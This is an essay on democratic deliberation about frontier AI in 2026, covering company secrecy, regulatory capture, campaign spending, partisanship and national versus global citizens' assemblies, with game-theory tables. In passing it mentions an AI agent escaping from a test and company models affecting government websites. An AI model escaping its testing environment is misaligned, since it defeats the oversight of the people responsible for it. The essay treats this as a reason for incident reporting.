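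Her argument against slowing research is persuasive, but it also implies that secrecy can work only for a limited time. If a rival is likely to find the same flaw, withholding it only gives people time to replace the affected systems, and they need to know which systems those are. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement, so it supports this kind of testing in general but is not an independent check on what the companies found.

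The companies and the government could safely disclose more than they did:

- roughly when each company found the weaknesses, and how long it waited before telling the government
- how many people can see the findings, and who checks that nobody has stolen them
- an outside panel's view of whether an attack would be practical today, in five years or only in theory
- who decided what to withhold, and when they will reconsider

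The companies could also let people check their account later. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the companies wrote down the full history now and published only its hash, they could release the history once the danger had passed. Anyone could then confirm that it had not been rewritten, provided the hashing method was not one of the things the companies' models had learned to break.

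In the meantime, somebody the public trusts has to see the evidence. That December, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Parliament has a permanent body for this kind of work, the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members see classified material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. A citizens' assembly could rely on a similar group for facts and concentrate on the rules, such as how long a company may keep a dangerous discovery secret.

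Some AI secrets do not protect the public. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official complained. Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. That may be a fair reason for a short delay, but it lets the company control when the public finds out, because the company decides when its review is finished.

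Information about the pace of development is easier to share. Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had promised to publish more detail about how much AI tools were speeding up its own work. Such figures would be of little use to a hacker, but they would help an assembly judge how urgent its task was.

### Who sets the terms

In September, the Associated Press examined why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own products (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it interviewed thought the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. Both companies wanted to sell shares on the stock market, and the midterm elections were weeks away. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and called for a pause, and the companies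 used the attention to publicise their safety work.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said more bluntly that the companies were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason". His comments appear later in the same story, which Hürriyet Daily News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its representatives argued that independent auditors should check the companies' progress if the government would not regulate. Anthropic's chief, Amodei, had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that such advocacy "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

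In November, Trump's adviser David Sacks made the same accusation, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The argument behind the phrase, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, is that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but many small developers of custom models cannot. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of sales for a company with sales of $10 billion, and half of sales for a startup with sales of $10 million.

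That objection is sound against auditing every model, but weaker against a rule that covers only frontier models, since few startups can afford to build one. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply only to a frontier model much more capable than its predecessors. Exempting small models carries a risk, however, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and his industry invests in startups. Because everyone in this exchange may have a stake in the answer, there is good reason to consult people without one.

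Suspicion of the companies crosses party lines. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, favored regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

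Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world might need a way to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that this was not "a genuine call to slow down". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of sincerity, reproduced in Willison (2026), in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. He was right, though, that a company asking for restraint should be willing to accept some before its rivals do. Anthropic has accepted some, with its delayed training and 14-day wait, but much less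 than it wants a law to require.

There is also evidence that the fear inside the companies is real. According to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their employer, so the details of a company's proposals are a better way to detect capture.

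Curi reports that Anthropic's draft of an AI safety bill defined a catastrophic AI incident as one causing 50 or more deaths, and that it would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. After a backlash, one of the company's senior policy officials retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic's position is that federal law should override state laws only if the federal rules are rigorous. California and other states already define catastrophe by a number of deaths. The figure of 50 may be reasonable, but a company wrote this first answer to how much harm deserves special treatment, a question of judgement that suits a citizens' assembly.

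### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules instead of differing state laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are early sums, not totals for the midterms, but they show that industry money went to both sides of the debate over AI rules, so an AI company might have helped to pay for an advertisement in favour of AI safety.

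The industry's campaign groups did poorly in November despite their spending, which may even have become a liability. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Curi that his party needed to "make the AI industry's political money an issue". Campaign spending can still determine which arguments people hear, and few groups without wealthy backers can afford to compete.

A public discussion of frontier safety cannot exclude the companies, because they hold much of the evidence. It can include them as witnesses, as Byrne's committee did when it had them respond to their former employees. An assembly could do the same. It could also use public funds, let critics and companies check the same briefing, and publish any payments speakers had received from AI companies or campaign groups. These measures would not stop companies from advertising to people outside the assembly.

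### Fear and reassurance

A minister may worry more about panic than about company influence. *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (Politics Home, 1 October 2026) reported Kanishka Narayan's complaint about the mood in British politics. "Doomerism" is a dismissive name for the belief that AI will probably end in disaster. Narayan wanted the government to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", the equally confident belief that AI will bring prosperity.

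American politicians had similar complaints. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". Legislators told Curi that AI executives alternate between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

The polls show little sign of panic. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between February and late September, even after two weeks of alarming headlines. More Americans did put AI among their top issues that autumn. The warnings may have contributed, and so may the election campaign.

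Reassurance can mislead people too. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the minister's reasons, which were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owner, but that risk is not a ban on training. A shortage of data centres is not a safety rule either, and it would end if someone built them. Two months later, Burnham was describing a world near "a dangerous tipping point",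 so a citizen who had listened to both men would have had good reason to be confused.

### Whether the parties will divide

Party loyalty may damage a public discussion more than fear does. Once voters treat a question as a test of which side they are on, new evidence changes few minds. In YouGov's poll at about the start of June 2026, the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast was five points higher than the share of Republicans. In AP-NORC's September survey, the gap was 22 points. Part of the increase may come from differences in the pollsters' methods, but it is also what one would expect if Republicans were starting to follow a president who called the danger a hoax. Most Republicans still disagreed with him.

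Deliberation may reduce partisan division. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues, including immigration and healthcare. Compared with a control group, participants moved closer to the other party on many policies and felt more warmly towards its supporters. Fishkin invented the method, so a replication by someone else would be more convincing, and the event did not affect the millions of voters who were not there. The result still suggests that an assembly on AI should meet before the parties have settled into opposite positions, which in the United States may mean soon.

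### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

The last worry is that a national conversation about catastrophe will neglect the harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as the use of AI in war. She also thought AI companies were more comfortable with the subject of existential risk than with surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres.

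In Britain, leaders of ten organisations working on human rights and technology made a related complaint. They included Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the legal charity JUSTICE. On 17 November they wrote to Burnham that the government had missed its deadline, three days earlier, for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report on AI. They described systems that had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and others that made life-changing decisions about refugees without proper scrutiny. They asked for an AI bill that would, at a minimum:

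- put legal duties on everyone involved in developing and using an AI system
- prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights
- create an independent regulator with enough power and money to enforce the rules
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights
- contain no exemptions that would weaken these protections

The letter is good evidence that the government was neglecting these harms, but it offers no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. The signatories did not blame such talk, and ministers can miss a deadline for many other reasons.

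In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

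The experiments took place before the events of 2026, and reading a few headlines is different from living through months of warnings. But behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with their results. Candidates in the midterms talked mostly about other effects of AI, and the Swiss assembly, which could choose its own priorities, proposed almost nothing on frontier models. Extinction is the subject more likely to be left out when citizens set the agenda.

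Ministers' time is limited in a way that people's concern is not. A parliamentary session has room for only so many bills, and a civil servant drafting an international standard for frontier models cannot spend the same afternoon on welfare algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi did not study that kind of crowding out. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, and the measures No 10 announced on 30 November were mainly about preventing catastrophe.

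Some measures would serve both purposes. A duty to report incidents could cover both an agent that escapes from a test and an algorithm that wrongly stops someone's benefits. The independent regulator that the rights groups want could fill some of the gaps Byrne's committee found in the oversight of frontier models. A single bill could deal with much of this. The two groups would still compete over what the regulator did first, and an assembly could help settle that if its organisers gave it both subjects and enough time for each.

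## Whether the discussion should be national

An assembly's recommendations need a government that can carry them out, and for rules on frontier models that is usually a national one. But a model released in San Francisco can be used to attack a hospital in Nairobi, and Kenyan voters have no say in the release. The people with legal power over a developer are therefore only a small part of the people at risk. Polls do not help much in choosing between levels of government. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad idea of how the public judges proposals at each level.

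### The case for national governments

A national legislature can force a company to act. Congress could require a licence for every frontier model, demand test results and punish a developer that hid them. No international body has such powers over a private company. Voters can also remove national politicians who ignore them, but they cannot vote out a United Nations (UN) forum.

National discussion also affects what a government can promise abroad. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator needs a deal that both foreign governments and people at home will accept. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked that domestic support in the United States. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that spared developing countries from cuts or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's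 government signed the protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. An AI treaty would need the same majority, so an American president who negotiated one without support in both parties could easily fail to get it ratified.

A citizens' assembly alone would not provide that support. *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) argues that such assemblies are not a way to restore trust. Most people never take part in one, and those who distrust the government may distrust an assembly it set up. A government would still need to win the argument in parliament and at elections.

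### States and cities

State governments may act sooner than Congress. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. More than a year later, Congress had not passed an equivalent law. California's law also has unusual reach for a state law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there.

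A state cannot sign a treaty or control exports, however, and it has little access to secret intelligence. Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. A federal law could solve that problem, but if Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on rules at least as strict, the country could have less protection than it has now.

Cities and counties can often refuse permission for a data centre, so a local debate about one has the advantage of ending in a definite decision. But it is a poor substitute for a debate about AI safety, because a developer that cannot build in one county can train the same model in another.

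### Countries with frontier developers and countries without

The United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers, so a national conversation matters most there. Their governments can inspect or stop training before a model exists. But a conversation in either country would exclude most of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American assembly that decided how great a risk of catastrophe was acceptable would be deciding for the other 96% as well.

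Elsewhere, governments mostly have to deal with models that others have already built. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes three options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign frontier models and depend on the states that control them, which might restrict the service or withhold the best versions. They can limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Or several of them can pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models.

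This would be a good subject for a national assembly, because it depends on how people weigh independence, prosperity and safety. The third option would give these countries more control but also add another developer to the race.

Countries without a frontier developer can still bar a company from selling to their citizens. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, recommended this for companies that fail basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The threat works better for large markets. Suppose a model earns $24 billion a year and a safety requirement would delay its release everywhere by two months, at a cost of $4 billion in sales. A country with 2% of the sales could withhold only $480 million a year, so the company may prefer to leave that market. A group of countries with a quarter of the sales could withhold $6 billion a year, which is more than the delay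 would cost.

Exclusion also protects people from only some dangers. It can keep a hospital from buying an unreliable model, but a criminal abroad could still use that model to attack the hospital. It also wouldn't help much if a developer lost control of a system in another country.

Britain is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the AI Security Institute still relies on developers' cooperation. A British conversation could settle what the government should require by law and what it should seek from other countries during its G20 presidency, but not how fast American companies develop AI.

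### The proposal for a global assembly

Landemore wrote her September 2026 proposal for a worldwide assembly with Audrey Tang, who is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They describe a race among AI companies inside a race between the American and Chinese governments, each of which fears that slowing down would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

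People often describe such a race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a *stag hunt*, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can catch a hare alone, but the stag will then escape. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only after coming to doubt that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

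To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose two countries each choose whether to pace AI development or race. A higher number means a better result for the country making the choice.

| Stag hunt | If the other country paces | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is always worth 3. Pacing is better only when *p* is above 75%. A country that is 70% sure its rival will pace should therefore race, even though both countries would be better off if they both paced.

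Agreement on pacing is harder to reach when there are more competitors. Suppose pacing works only if three other countries join, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the others. The chance that all three join is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is too low. Mid-sized economies that built their own frontier models could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Now suppose that racing is worth 5 against a country that paces, because the lead is so valuable.

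| Prisoner's dilemma | If the other country paces | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 3 |

Racing is now better in both columns, so a country should race even if it is certain its rival will pace, and assurance does not help. Both countries race and get 3, although each would get 4 if both paced.

Verification can still help if it catches cheating early. Suppose inspectors caught a cheating country a quarter of the way through an agreement, after which both countries would race. The cheating country would get 5 for a quarter of the time and 3 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would have got by pacing. The honest country would average 2.25 instead of 0. Each country would then do better by pacing if it were more than 60% sure the other would pace too. Early detection would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It would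 not work if a few months' lead were enough to win the race, since the cheating country would keep its advantage after it was caught.

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness all sides find credible. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September could help with verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to feel reassured. The assembly is meant to be a more credible witness because it would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier developers and national governments.

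Another argument for national action is that Congress could require all American AI companies to slow down at the same time and punish any that cheated, so the race between them would not need a global observer. The case for a worldwide assembly would depend on whether it could help with the race between governments.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

At the UN on 21 September 2026, a group of countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Reports put the number between 20 and 22. According to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), they and the European Union also wanted to explore creating an international body to set and enforce standards. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that neither the United States nor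 China had joined.

In his final address to the General Assembly the next day, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

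A year earlier, more than 300 prominent people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Few of the countries that responded most readily in September had a frontier AI developer to restrain.

Trump's position does not fit the stag hunt well. If he really thinks the danger is a hoax, he probably values a shared slowdown at less than 3, which makes racing the better choice even with perfect trust. But his administration has intervened twice over fears of cyberattacks, which suggests more caution. It may see a shared danger in particular kinds of misuse but not in rapid development itself.

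China's preferences are harder to infer. Its state media reported the UN's calls for global governance, but that committed the government to nothing. If China thinks it is behind, it may suspect that an agreement to pace would keep it there, and so value joint pacing less than the United States does.

The more both governments believe that an uncontrolled system would harm whoever built it, the better the stag hunt describes their situation. Shared evidence of danger could therefore matter more now than assurance about the other side's behaviour. Governments can exchange such evidence directly, and Trump and Xi Jinping had planned to meet in late September, two weeks after the panel discussion in Hendrix (2026), *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

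### Whether an assembly could change their minds

A private group has helped rival powers check on each other before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that scientists could monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet site that summer. Their work helped show that on-site monitoring was possible, without depending on an agreement between the two governments' negotiators.

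Those witnesses were specialists with instruments, whereas forty or a hundred people chosen by lottery could not find out for themselves whether a Chinese data centre was secretly training a larger model. They could question the inspectors in public or say beforehand what should count as cheating, but intelligence agencies would have little reason to trust the members' opinion over their own information.

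Independence would also be hard to achieve. China claims Taiwan as its territory and is unlikely to see a proposal from a serving Taiwanese official as neutral. Some American politicians would distrust any body that included people living under Chinese censorship, who might not feel free to criticise their government. The assembly would also need funding from someone other than a government or an AI company. Landemore's August plan to consult people through the companies' own chatbots would have reached far more people but would not have met this standard of independence.

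A worldwide lottery would also give Americans few seats in the assembly. If 105 seats were shared in proportion to population, about 18 would go to China, four to the United States and one to Britain. That is fair to the people at risk, but an American senator could easily dismiss the result as the opinion of foreigners.

An assembly is more likely to change what a government wants than what it believes about its rival. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. If discussion made that view matter more in elections, an American president would have more to gain from joint pacing. Chinese citizens cannot put the same pressure on their leaders, so the American government might change course alone, and in both tables a country that paces alone gets 0. It would be safest for the American public to push for a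 verified agreement rather than for slowing down regardless of what China does.

### Citizens and the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect public discussions to existing international meetings. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British non-profit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI. The campaign's listed supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, which ran the Belgian panel.

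Its main target is the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children.

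Before that session, Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, made several recommendations:

- Show delegates the results of public discussions that have already taken place.
- Let citizens in those discussions question experts at the Dialogue by video link.
- Identify questions that need wider deliberation, and invite assemblies around the world to report on them to the 2027 session.
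- Give a future transnational assembly a formal place in the Dialogue, including a chance to influence its agenda.
- Track what happens to the public's suggestions, and tell participants.

These steps are modest enough for the UN to adopt quickly. But the Dialogue is for exchanging ideas and cannot order a developer or a government to do anything, so citizens could be listened to carefully there and still have no influence over a frontier model.

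Connected by Data set out a wider range of possibilities in a 2024 paper on global citizen deliberation, which Davies (2024) introduced in *OpenGovHub discussion*. The paper's five options differ in how much they depend on existing institutions.

| Option | A similar exercise | Main difficulty for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review an AI summit or scientific report | The People's Panel on AI, alongside Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit | Officials or scientists have already chosen the subject |
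| An independent global assembly | The 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate | No government has to act on the result |
| Local dialogues around the world | British classroom discussions about AI in 2025 | Groups may discuss different things, which makes results hard to combine |
| An online process that uses technology to combine many people's views | Landemore's plan to consult people through chatbots | It leaves out people without internet access and may depend on AI companies |
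| AI as a topic in assemblies on other subjects | An assembly on health that also discusses medical AI | Frontier models may get very little time |

Landemore and Tang's proposal belongs with the second option. The food and climate assembly suggests it is practical. Community Organisers' *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026) describes how 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met online over seven weeks. Local organisations recruited each member and supported them throughout, which would help people who have never joined an international video call. Seven weeks would also fit within the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, if organisers recruited the members beforehand.

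The classroom discussions have the best evidence of influence. Davies reports that more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks and that their views led to changes in government standards for generative AI in schools. The Department for Education had commissioned the project and could change the standards itself, whereas a global assembly on frontier models would have no sponsor with that power.

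The UN could give citizens' assemblies a more permanent home. Democracy International and Democracy Without Borders, two campaign groups, have proposed a common secretariat that would let any UN body call one. According to The Orbital, a website on planetary governance, the proposal relies on Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies. The five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto in the General Assembly, so the United States and China could not block the plan alone, though they could still ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations.

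### Connecting the levels

Davies recommends *subsidiarity*, the principle that the people affected should make each decision at the lowest possible level. This supports local control over most uses of AI. For example, a school may be the right level to decide on a classroom chatbot. Subsidiarity also supports global discussion of the gravest risks, because a model that could cause a worldwide catastrophe could affect everyone.

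He also wants a global "governance floor", a minimum standard that countries could exceed. This works well for harms that stay within a country, since a government can ban facial recognition in its own streets whatever its neighbours do. It works less well for catastrophic risks. Suppose a British assembly would accept no more than a 1-in-50,000 chance of disaster from a new model, and an American one would accept 1 in 5,000. An American company could then release a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is within the American limit but five times the risk the British had accepted. Britain would still be in danger even if it refused to use the model. For risks of this kind, the minimum standard in the countries that host developers is worth negotiating over because in practice it sets the limit for everyone.

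National assemblies could prepare for that negotiation by answering the same few questions, such as how much risk a medical breakthrough would justify, what evidence should end a waiting period and what their country would give up for a verified agreement. Organisers could give every assembly the same technical briefing but let each country add its own concerns. A global assembly could then concentrate on the disagreements, asking whether a country accepted more risk because its people valued the benefits more, expected other people to bear the harm or had misunderstood the evidence.

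Its findings could also improve the national discussions. American participants could hear from people who would share the danger of a release but might wait years for its benefits. People in countries without a frontier developer could learn what the host governments were willing to trade, and then ask their own ministers for something achievable.

The next UN *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. A nine-month national assembly that began in December 2026 would finish too late for it, but a seven-week global assembly could report in time if recruitment started in January. Governments would then have to respond, and the best place for them to do so is in their own legislatures, where elected members can question the minister responsible.
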